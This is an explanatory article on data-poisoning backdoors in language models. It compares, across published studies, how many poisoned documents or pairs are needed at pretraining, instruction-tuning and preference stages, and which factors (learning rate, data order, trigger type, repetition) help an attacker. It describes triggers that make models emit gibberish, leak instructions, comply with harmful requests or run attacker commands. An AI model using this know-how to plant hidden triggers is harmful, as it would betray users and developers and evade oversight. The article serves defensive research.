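# How Many Poisoned Examples an Attack Needs in Pretraining and in Fine-Tuning

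## Training stages and where poisoned examples can enter

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker writes or alters some of the examples a machine-learning model is trained on, without breaking into the developer's computers or touching the model. The developer then unknowingly trains on those examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are attractive targets because they learn from more text than any staff could read, and most of it comes from strangers on the web.

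Developers train a language model in several stages, each with a different dataset. The first stage, pretraining, uses billions of documents. The later fine-tuning stages, which teach the model to answer questions and follow instructions, use a few million examples at most and sometimes far fewer. An attacker with a particular goal, such as making the model answer dangerous requests, might try to achieve it by poisoning any of these datasets.

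### The stages of training

Most companies keep their training data secret, but in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The family has a "Think" version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, so the later stages come in two sizes, one for each version. Commercial recipes will differ in their details, but the order of the stages is common. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed the Olmo 3 structure when they built their own models to attack.

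| Stage | One example | Size in Olmo 3 | Who supplies the text | What checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A document, such as a web page | 3.87 billion documents (5.93 trillion tokens) | Web crawl (76% of tokens), academic PDFs, public code | Automatic filters |
| Midtraining | A document or a worked problem | 236 million documents (100 billion tokens) | Selected web pages, model-written problems, older instruction data | Automatic filters, trial training runs |
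| Instruction tuning | A prompt and the desired response | 2.15 to 2.27 million pairs | Open datasets and chatbot users for prompts; mostly other models for responses | Automatic filters, test cases |
| Preference training | A prompt with a better and a worse response | 200,000 to 259,922 pairs | Largely the same prompts; other models for both responses | Filters on the better response; a model as judge for some pairs |
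| Reinforcement learning | A prompt and a way to score the answer | 104,869 to 171,950 prompts | Open problem sets, chatbot users | Automatic tests, some filtering by hand |
| Task-specific fine-tuning | A prompt and a response for one use | Not part of the recipe | A customer or a third party | Whatever the customer sets up |

Pretraining uses unlabeled documents and adjusts the model's parameters to make each token (a word or a piece of one) more probable given the tokens before it. The average document in Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 1,500 tokens long, roughly the length of a two-page article.

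The heavy filtering before this stage is designed to improve quality, not to detect deliberate manipulation. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion crawled documents and removed 84.6% of them using simple rules about spam, length, odd symbols, repetition and language. Deduplication cut the remainder from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion, and a small classifier then scored each remaining document for quality. Because deduplication collapses near-identical pages, an attacker gains little by posting the same page a thousand times. Quality scoring, however, could help an attacker. The training mix repeats the highest-scoring web documents up to seven times, so a poisoned page that resembled good writing could count more than once.

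Midtraining continues the same kind of training for a shorter time on better text. The distinction between web data and curated data is less clear at this stage. Its sources include multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from Reddit threads, so a Reddit comment can reach this stage in rewritten form. Another source is the instruction data from an earlier project, Tülu 3. Ettinger and colleagues used an expanded set that includes examples the Tülu 3 team had filtered out of its final version, so examples rejected for one stage can enter at another.

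After these stages the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches it to answer by training it on pairs of requests and suitable responses, such as a request for a summary and a good summary, a coding question and working code, or a request for help with a crime and a refusal. In the Instruct dataset, about 110,000 of the 2.15 million pairs (5%) come from safety datasets. An attacker who wants the model to comply with harmful requests is working against these safety examples.

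How easily an attacker could poison these pairs depends on who writes them. About 302,000 of the Instruct prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ordinary users and a chatbot, so anyone who used that chatbot could have put a prompt into the dataset. Inserting a response would have been harder, because Ettinger and colleagues had newer models write new responses to replace the old ones. For part of the Think data, however, they took finished responses directly from other groups' open datasets, and anyone who could tamper with one of those datasets would control both the prompt and the response.

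Preference training teaches the model which of two responses is better. In the older method, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the preferred response, and the developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with an algorithm called PPO. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Olmo 3 uses DPO, and people do not label its pairs. For most pairs, a large model wrote the "better" response and a much smaller model from the same family wrote the "worse" one, on the theory that the model learns from the difference between them. The team deliberately left the worse responses unfiltered.

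In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, each example consists of a problem and a means of scoring responses, with no response to imitate: a math question with its reference answer, a programming task with test cases, or an instruction with a function that checks whether the response follows it. The model writes several attempts, and training favors the ones that score well. Open-ended chat prompts have no answer to check against, so another language model grades the response between 0 and 1. Poison at this stage would have to be in the problem, the reference answer or the tests.

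Task-specific fine-tuning happens after the developer has finished training the model. A company trains the finished model further on its own data, such as support transcripts, or on a dataset it found online. It can do this without having the model's parameters on its own machines. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, repeated some of their fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface for customers. Fine-tuning datasets have no typical size. Even if a dataset is small enough for one person to read in full, it may go unread.

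Post-training, which is everything the developer does after base-model training (instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning), uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens for the whole post-training of the Olmo 3 family, under 1% of the pretraining figure. It also lists a second open recipe with 8 trillion tokens in its first stage and 37.5 billion in post-training, or about 0.5%. The gap is wider when measured in examples. Olmo 3 has roughly 1,800 pretraining documents for every instruction pair in the Instruct set, and 15,000 for every preference pair.

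### Backdoors and how to measure them

Suppose an attacker wants a model to write English as usual but switch to German whenever a certain code phrase appears. Souly and colleagues used a version of this harmless goal in their experiments, partly because they could measure the switch in a model before any instruction tuning.

Every training document in which the code phrase leads into German is a *poisoned example*. The code phrase is the *trigger*, and the behavior it sets off, which is otherwise absent, is a *backdoor*. To test for it, a researcher might add the phrase to 200 English prompts and count the German answers. If there are 180, the *attack success rate* (ASR) is 90%. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needed to reach that rate is the *poison budget*, and their share of the dataset is the *poison rate*.

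A high ASR alone does not show a backdoor, since a model that always answered in German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in English, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for prompts with a phrase that only resembles the trigger. A backdoor that scores high on all three is precise and hard to find by ordinary testing, because a tester who does not know the trigger sees a normal model.

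The trigger can be a strange string that the attacker inserts into the prompt, or it can be ordinary text. Hu and colleagues tested both kinds, including a type of file path that might already be on the victim's machine. With an ordinary trigger like this, the victim can set off the backdoor without the attacker inserting anything into the prompt.

*Persistence* is whether the planted behavior remains after later training. If the developer follows the poisoned stage with two million clean instruction pairs and the model still switches to German, the backdoor has persisted. Researchers use different thresholds for persistence. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after instruction tuning and DPO, compared with a model trained without poison. An attack that works one time in twenty could meet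 this threshold. Hu and colleagues report the ASR itself after each stage, which is more informative. Their measurements also show that a backdoor can become more visible after a later stage. Theirs was barely visible after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and became apparent once instruction tuning had taught it that format.

Some poisoning involves no trigger. Of the four attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, three were backdoors: one made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its private instructions, and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, aimed to make the model prefer one product over a rival, or get a fact wrong, for every user who asked. A defender doesn't have to guess a secret phrase to find this kind of poisoning, since anyone who asks the right question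 can see the result. But it can also harm users who never enter a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need access to their prompts. An unpoisoned model also has preferences and makes mistakes, so the attack's effect has to be measured as the shift from that model's answers.

### Which stage needs the fewest examples

At which stage does an attacker need the fewest poisoned examples to achieve the same goal? If that stage uses a small, curated dataset, are those few examples easier to find?

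It would be natural to expect that a bigger dataset needs proportionally more poison. If that were so, pretraining would be a hopeless target and the small datasets would carry nearly all the risk. The expectation looks doubtful, at least for simple attacks: Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor, whether the model was small or twenty times larger. A fixed number like that makes the two halves of the question pull against each other. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 250 documents would be one in 15 million. In its larger preference dataset, 250 pairs would be about one in a thousand, and a reviewer sampling at random would have some chance of running into one. (Whether 250 would be enough there is a separate matter.)

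The order of the stages also matters. The effect of poisoned pretraining data has to survive instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to reach users, whereas there may be no further training after a customer's fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues make the usual argument that access to post-training data allows stronger attacks but is "arguably less practical". Companies often verify that data by hand and curate it heavily, they argue, while a pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to verify.

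The argument is sensible, and the part about pretraining is hard to dispute for a dataset of 3.87 billion documents. The other claims have less support. Zhang and colleagues poison only pretraining data in their own experiments, so the claim about potency rests on attacks that other groups ran, with other models and other goals. The claim about curation concerns proprietary datasets, which outsiders cannot inspect, and the public evidence suggests something weaker than verification by hand. For their own models' preference data, Zhang and colleagues used a well-known public dataset, HH-RLHF, and found that some of the responses marked as better were unsafe, though no attacker had planted them. They used a classifier to filter out these responses.

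Olmo 3 is similar. The team curated its post-training data by choosing sources, testing mixtures and discarding a great deal, but programs and other models did most of the checking. People checked examples only occasionally, as when someone removed unsuitable chat prompts from the reinforcement-learning set by hand. A large company may well pay for closer reading than a research institute can, but it may also buy examples from outside contractors, whom Souly and colleagues mention as a possible way for poisoned examples to enter.

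Two years after Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues use the same premise. They write that post-training data is "usually privately curated and safe", and they poison only the pretraining corpus. This is reasonable for an experiment on pretraining, but it assumes that the smaller datasets are safe. A team can choose every source carefully and still miss a few hundred bad pairs among two million.

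## Converting reported budgets into comparable numbers

Researchers report poison budgets in different units. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a gibberish backdoor, while Zhang and colleagues needed 0.001% of the training data for the same goal. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned 2% of their refusal examples to make a model comply with harmful requests. That 2% was only 90 examples, the fewest of the three attacks, even though the percentage is two thousand times that of Zhang and colleagues.

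### Fix the goal and the success threshold

Budgets are comparable only between attacks with the same goal, and even then researchers define success differently. Both gibberish experiments used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. (At a perplexity of 100, the average token had about a 1% chance.) Zhang and colleagues counted any response above 100 as gibberish and reported the share of such responses. Souly and colleagues averaged perplexity over 300 test prompts and called the attack a success if the trigger raised the average by more than 50. Neither measure can be calculated from the other, because a few very improbable responses can raise the average while the rest stay readable. The difference probably matters little here, since the successful attacks ended with increases above 200, but a borderline result could pass one test and fail the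 other.

Papers also differ in how they measure harmful compliance. Souly and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the responses, Zhang and colleagues used a safety classifier, and Sanderson and colleagues judged responses by inspection. Sanderson and colleagues counted nonsense as a failure, but they counted an offer to help as a success even if the response contained no harmful content.

A published budget is only the smallest amount that worked among those the team tried, so it is safer to treat it as a range. Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 documents, and 100 failed, so the real minimum is between 100 and 250. Zhang and colleagues cut their rate tenfold at each step, so their real minimum could be almost ten times lower than the figure they report.

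### Turn rates into counts and tokens

In pretraining papers, a poison rate is usually a share of tokens. Two steps convert it:

- poisoned tokens = poison rate × tokens in the training run
- poisoned examples = poisoned tokens ÷ average length of a poisoned example

Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, and so did Hu and colleagues in their main experiments. For a run of that size, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, 0.001% is 1 million and 0.0005% is 500,000.

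The same arithmetic, reversed, converts a document count into a poisoning rate. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the poison made up 0.00016%. For a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. The rates differ by a factor of about 22, although the attacker supplied the same number of documents.

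Converting the two gibberish results to tokens removes most of the apparent gap. The rates, 0.001% and 0.00016%, are about six times apart, while the token counts, 1 million and 420,000, are 2.4 times apart. If we treat both budgets as ranges, Souly and colleagues place the minimum between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues place it between 100,000 and 1 million. The first range lies inside the second, so the two experiments are consistent on the budget.

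Differences in document length can mislead as much as differences in run size. Hu and colleagues report smaller budgets of 0.01% (50,000 documents) and 0.0005% (2,500 documents), which both work out to about 200 tokens per document. Their 2,500 documents are ten times as many as the 250 of Souly and colleagues, but contain only slightly more text (500,000 tokens against 420,000). Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and those attacks never worked. Those documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues used, and the goal was harder, so the result shouldn't be read as a failure to replicate Souly and colleagues' finding.

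Some papers report budgets in batches, the groups of examples a model processes between updates. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch run, which they call "a very small amount of poisoned data". That is 0.0035% of the run, the same rate as 250 documents in their smallest model's run. But each batch holds 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so five batches contain 5,120 poisoned examples and 10.5 million tokens, about 20 times as many examples and 25 times as many tokens as the 250 documents. The token count also depends on whether it includes unaltered text. The attack changed only 300 tokens in each sequence (plus the trigger), so counting just the altered text gives 1.5 million tokens.

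### Find what the percentage is a percentage of

The instruction dataset of Sanderson and colleagues has 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals, for a total of 24,500 examples. Their poison rate is a share of the refusals, so 2% means 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole dataset. Taking 2% of all 24,500 would give 490 examples, more than five times the actual number.

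For preference data, the same team's percentages are shares of preference pairs, but they add these to percentages of refusals. In one comparison with a "total budget" of 1.5%, they poison either 1.5% of the pairs, or 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs. Half a percent of the refusals is about 22 examples, which matches half a percent of the pairs only if there are 4,500 pairs. If there are more, the split attack uses fewer poisoned examples than the attack on pairs alone.

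They also describe 2% of refusals plus 0.5% of pairs as a greater budget than 0.5% of refusals plus 1% of pairs. The first budget contains more poisoned examples only if the preference dataset has fewer than 13,500 pairs. Any claim about the best way to split a fixed budget therefore depends on the dataset's size, though their finding that poison at two stages works better together does not.

A percentage can also refer to a single data source. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, the model family they copied, so the attacker would control less than 0.3% of the total.

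A percentage gives little idea of how many poisoned examples an attack needs unless the size of the dataset is also known. In a customer's fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples, 1% is 20. In the 2.15 million pairs of Olmo 3's Instruct dataset, 1% is 21,500, about a thousand times as many. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 1% would be 38.7 million documents.

### Check when the team measured success

In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% immediately after instruction tuning, but the ASR was close to zero after clean DPO or PPO. With their smallest model, the ASR after clean DPO was 0% even with 180 examples. The figure of 90 is therefore relevant to a company that fine-tunes a finished model and then deploys it, but it is far too low an estimate of what an attack needs when a developer still has preference training to do.

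The error can go the other way, since the backdoor of Hu and colleagues worked more often after instruction tuning. With the ordinary-text trigger, their largest model's average success rate was 30.2% before instruction tuning and 92.0% after, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

Pretraining budgets for harmful compliance have to come from tests run after safety training. Souly and colleagues point out that a pretrained model with no safety training will continue a harmful prompt with harmful text anyway, so the trigger makes no visible difference. Budgets for gibberish can come from tests before or after safety training. The 250-document result comes from a test at the end of pretraining, and the 0.001% result comes from one after instruction tuning and DPO.

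### Count the passes and the attempts

Training on a dataset five times exposes the model to each poisoned example five times. Hu and colleagues made one pass over their pretraining data but five over their instruction data, so 50 poisoned pairs in the instruction data would produce 250 exposures. Sanderson and colleagues made one pass at each stage. Olmo 3's training data includes its best web pages seven times, so 250 well-written poisoned pages could produce 1,750 exposures.

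A reported budget can also include many repeats of the same text. For their attack on the model's opinions and factual beliefs, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 training prompts for each of 100 comparisons, or 4,000 in all. Even at a generous 100 tokens per exchange, each would have to appear about 250 times to fill their budget of 100 million tokens. An attacker on the real web would have to get those repeats past deduplication, so it is worth recording both the number of distinct texts and the total.

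Other training settings also matter. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they lowered the learning rate (the size of each update to the model). A fourfold gap between two fine-tuning budgets may therefore reflect only a difference in learning rate. Chance also affects the results. The 30.2% average above came from three training runs with the same budget, and their results ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%.

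The success rate measured at test time depends on how many tries the attacker gets at each prompt. Hu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt and reported two success rates from them. After all post-training, the ordinary-text trigger produced the attacker's command in 50.9% of all responses, and in at least one of the 32 responses for 92.7% of prompts. For the rare-string trigger, the figures were 1.8% and 10.5%.

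If a paper gives only the success rate per attempt, or only the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts, readers cannot calculate the other. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³². For *p* = 1.8% this gives 44%, but the measured figure was 10.5%, because most prompts never set off the backdoor and some set it off repeatedly.

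Hu and colleagues defend the looser measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is fair for their attack, where one success runs the attacker's code on someone's machine. For an attack that makes a chatbot recommend the wrong printer, the rate per response better reflects the harm. Zhang and colleagues also allowed several attempts in one test, scoring the theft of a private prompt by the best of 10 responses.

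The number of attempts matters most when the effect is small. With 2,500 documents, Hu and colleagues report success on 1.4% of prompts when each prompt gets 32 attempts. The success rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. With one attempt at each of the 250 prompts that Sanderson and colleagues tested, a backdoor this weak would most likely produce no successes, and a team could honestly report an ASR of zero.

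### Choose between examples, tokens and rates

The table shows five budgets after conversion.

| Attack | Budget as reported | Poisoned examples | Poisoned tokens | Result, and when measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | 250 | 420,000 | Perplexity up by more than 200, end of pretraining |
| Gibberish, Zhang and colleagues | 0.001% of tokens | About 600 at 1,680 tokens each; 5,000 at 200 | 1 million | Clear effect, after DPO |
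| Attacker's command, Hu and colleagues | 0.0005% of tokens | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.07% per attempt, 1.4% in 32, after all post-training |
| Attacker's command, Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of tokens | About 500,000 at 200 tokens each | 100 million | 1.8% or 50.9% per attempt, depending on the trigger, after all post-training |
| Harmful compliance, Sanderson and colleagues | 2% of refusals | 90 | Under 93,000 | Over 90%, right after instruction tuning |

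The number of examples is the best unit for most purposes because it is how many items an attacker has to plant and a reviewer has to catch. Token counts are a useful second figure for pretraining, where one team's documents can be eight times as long as another's. The poisoning rate is the right number for a defender who samples a dataset at random, because it is the chance that any one draw is poisoned. But it is the worst of the three measures of an attack's difficulty, since it changes whenever the developer adds clean data. Souly and colleagues have some grounds for complaining that earlier work often reported only the rate.

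Even counts are hard to compare across stages, because a poisoned example takes a different amount of work at each one. A poisoned web page can be easy to write. Souly and colleagues joined the opening of a public document to random tokens, and Hu and colleagues had a language model write theirs. Getting the page into a crawl and past the filters is harder. A poisoned preference pair may need no new response. Sanderson and colleagues added the trigger to an existing prompt and swapped the labels on the two existing responses, which takes seconds for the few people who can edit the dataset. A count of pages that anyone can post can't be converted into a count of pairs that only a contractor can alter, so a comparison across stages should give the access required next to the count.

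### A checklist for reading a poisoning paper

1. What is the attacker's goal, and what exactly counts as a success?
2. Which smaller budget did the team try, and did it fail?
3. What is the percentage a share of, and how big is that base?
4. How long is one poisoned example, and how many are distinct?
5. Which training stages came between the poison and the test?
6. How many times did the model see each example?
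7. How many prompts, attempts per prompt and training runs are behind the success rate?
8. What access would an attacker need to plant one example?

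## Does a larger clean dataset require more poison?

If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, attacking a company that fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples takes fewer poisoned examples than attacking a developer that uses two million. If the attack takes a fixed number of poisoned examples, the attacker needs the same number for both.

Most earlier experiments could not tell whether an attack needs a fixed amount of poison or a fixed share of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a fixed share was also a fixed amount. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier attacks on post-training data and found none that had varied the mixture of clean and poisoned examples. *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes and concluded that larger ones are easier to poison. But developers usually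 train larger models on more data, and the extra clean data might cancel that effect.

### Pretraining on 6 to 260 billion tokens

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether a larger clean dataset requires more poison. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing, so larger models got more data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and ran each of the 24 setups three times with different random seeds.

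Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to test an attack meant to make a model output gibberish when it sees a trigger. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The table gives approximate readings from the training curves Anthropic published for the 250-document runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poison's share of tokens | Point in training when gibberish begins | Rise in perplexity late in training |
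|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 75% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 45% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 55 to 60% | 400 to 500 |

The attack was weakest on the smallest model, even though poison made up more than 20 times as large a share of that model's training data as of the largest model's. This is the opposite of what we would expect if clean data diluted the poison. With 500 poisoned documents, the difference disappeared, and all four models began producing gibberish between about 25% and 55% of the way through training.

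The curves also suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data. Because the team scattered the documents evenly, a model given 500 of them has trained on about 250 by the halfway point, along with half of its clean data. A model given 250 reaches the same number only at the end, after all of its clean data. The curves line up closely when plotted against the number of poisoned documents seen, although the two models should behave differently at those points if share mattered. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish began after roughly 100 to 125 documents, so the failed attacks with 100 may have been only slightly too small.

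In the comparison across sizes, model size and clean data grow together. Larger models learn more from each example, which might make up for any dilution of the poison by clean data. Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text with the same poison rate, and attack success rose with every step up in size, which gives some reason to suspect this. Only the runs with half and double data separate the two factors, and they cover a fourfold range. In the 600-million-parameter model, gibberish began after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. That rules out the number of poisoned documents needed growing in proportion to the data, though three noisy runs per setup could hide a milder effect.

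A milder effect would matter for small models with very long training runs. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, or almost 850 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues tested at most 40 tokens per parameter.

They did test a wider range of poison rates in an experiment that took less compute. They used Pythia, an open family of models with saved copies available from throughout training. Starting from the halfway point, they resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included poisoned examples, which were meant to install a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Although the poison rate varied 50-fold, from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

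A likely reason is that a rare trigger almost never occurs in clean text. Training on a recipe or a news article changes the model's parameters, but it gives the model no practice at continuing normally after the trigger, so it does little to undo what the model learned from the poison. (A false fact is different, because clean documents that state the true one compete with it directly.)

The team concludes that larger models are easier targets, since a bigger crawl gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. In its own account, Anthropic is more reserved about how much this helps. It argues that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting any chosen page into the training data, not the exact number of documents, and that someone who could guarantee one page's inclusion could make that page longer.

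### Instruction tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The fine-tuning version of the experiment bears more directly on the company with 1,000 examples. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished open model from Meta that already refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever a trigger followed the request. Each dataset mixed three kinds of example:

- ordinary requests with ordinary answers
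- harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer (the poison)
- harmful requests without the trigger and with a refusal, in the same number as the poison

The researchers varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, shuffled them, trained for one pass in batches of 32, and reported the median of five runs for each setting. The attack's success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples, but a hundredfold increase in clean data barely changed it. The models still refused when the trigger was absent. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poison to reach a high success rate, but dataset size had just as little effect, both on this goal and on language switching.

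Almost all the added clean data was ordinary requests. The number of refusals, the clean examples closest to the poison, always matched the number of poisoned examples, so a run with 30 poisoned examples had only 30 refusals. A developer's dataset has far more (about 110,000 safety examples in Olmo 3's Instruct set), and this experiment can't show how much poison an attacker would need against those. Sanderson and colleagues tested an intermediate case, mixing 90 poisoned examples with more than 4,000 clean refusals, and the attack still worked over 90% of the time right after instruction tuning.

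### The fitted curves

Souly and colleagues also looked for equations that describe these results. For the Llama experiment they arrived at

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−*x*), where *x* = 0.86^*b*

Here *n* is the size of the dataset and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. As *b* grows, *x* shrinks towards zero, so *n*^(−*x*) approaches 1 and the dataset's size matters less and less.

With 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, *x* = 0.86^30 = 0.0108, and the attack success rate is 0.86 × 1,000^(−0.0108) = 0.86 × 0.928, or 80%. With the same 30 examples in a dataset of 100,000, the rate is 0.86 × 0.883, or 76%. Getting back to 80% takes about 34 examples, four more than in the smaller dataset, although the poison rate has fallen from 3% to 0.034%.

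| Poisoned examples | ASR from the formula, *n* = 1,000 | ASR from the formula, *n* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 85% |

So the small dataset does have a discount, but it shows up mostly in attacks too small to work reliably. For a fixed success rate, the number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, which is about as slowly as anything grows. Squaring the size of the dataset, from 1,000 to a million, would add fewer than five examples. (A million is ten times more than the team tested.)

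The formula is less reliable than its two decimal places suggest. The team found it by symbolic regression, in which a program tries combinations of simple operations, such as multiplication, powers and logarithms, until it finds a short equation that fits. They warn that many other equations would fit about as well over the same range, and that adding or dropping some data points, or allowing different operations, could produce a different one. Their fitting rules also favored an equation that included the dataset's size, so the presence of *n* in the Llama formula is not evidence that size matters.

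Some of the formulas also fit poorly with other results in the same paper. The Llama formula cannot predict a success rate above 86%, yet a model trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. For language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo, the formula ASR = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*) predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000, but the experiments needed 50 to 90. This gap seems inconsistent with the stated average error of less than one percentage point.

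The formula for Pythia, ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^*b*), omits the dataset's size and gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 80% when *b* is about 3.2. *b* almost certainly counts batches, since three poisoned examples would be astonishingly few, and in a related experiment Pythia learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples each. The formulas are good evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed depends only weakly on dataset size in these experiments, but they are a poor way to calculate that number.

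### What does change the number

The learning rate has a much larger effect than the dataset's size. At a lower rate, each poisoned example changes the model's parameters less, and Souly and colleagues found that attacks on Llama needed more of them. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern, with the more than fourfold range mentioned earlier. A customer who doubles the learning rate may therefore help an attacker more than one who removes most of the clean data.

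The position of the poison also matters. In most of the Llama runs, the team shuffled the poison through the whole dataset, but in others they put all of it at the beginning or the end. Shuffling worked best for the attacker. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because training on the ordinary examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the success rate was close to zero. Poison at the end worked about as well as shuffling if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. It failed when the learning rate fell steadily over the run, as it does in many training recipes, because the model was hardly changing by then.

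With only 20 poisoned examples, the result depended only on the order of the data. Poison placed before the ordinary examples left a backdoor that later training did not completely remove, while poison placed after them had no effect. When the poison came last, the attack also needed fewer poisoned examples after a short stretch of ordinary training than after a long one. The researchers suspect that ordinary fine-tuning shifts the model into a state from which the backdoor is harder to learn, but they say they have no good explanation for this.

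Pretraining showed no such resistance. The team inserted fully poisoned batches into Pythia after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data, holding the learning rate constant, and the model learned the backdoor equally fast each time. Clean training afterwards did weaken the backdoor. The finding that dataset size doesn't matter is therefore limited to clean data mixed in with the poison. Developers normally shuffle the data within a stage, so the finding applies there, but it doesn't cover a later stage of clean training.

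In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch). The attack needed more poisoned examples when their share of each poisoned batch was higher. For a given share, the spacing between poisoned batches made no difference to the number needed.

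They hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of separate gradient steps on poison for the attack to work. A hundred poisoned examples produce one such step if they share a batch, and a hundred if each is in a different batch. If this is right, it would help explain why large datasets offer so little protection. In a run as long as Pythia's, which had 143,000 batches, 250 poisoned documents scattered at random would nearly all land in separate batches, the most efficient arrangement for the attacker. A dataset of 1,000 examples with batches of 32 gives only about 31 steps per pass, so poisoned examples soon start to share batches. The team leaves the hypothesis for others to test, and expects that realistic attacks would rarely put enough poison in one batch for its density to matter.

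Even with all these settings fixed, an attack's success can depend heavily on which examples are poisoned. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three different backdoors and changed only which examples they poisoned, keeping the number the same. Success rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Most published counts come from examples picked at random, so an attacker who can test many sets on a similar model may need fewer.

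Chance similarly affects results near the threshold. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a sweep from 15 to 24 poisoned examples, with three random draws at each count. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added parameters that a company can train instead of the whole model. The average success rate rose from 31% to 94% over that range, and at 22 examples the standard deviation between draws was 22 percentage points. With that much variation, the difference between 30 and 34 examples in the Llama formula is too small to base plans on.

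### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report the result that fits worst with all this, a poison that works only after someone adds clean data. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer everything in German, then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted of numbers, so the examples contained no German. Every prompt included the same first name, which served as the trigger. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from seemingly unrelated output like this, if both started as the same model.

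A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on 5,000 of these examples never answered in German. With 100,000 clean number lists without the name added to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name was in the prompt and never when it was absent. Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poison alone produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned examples produced German at most 4% of the time.

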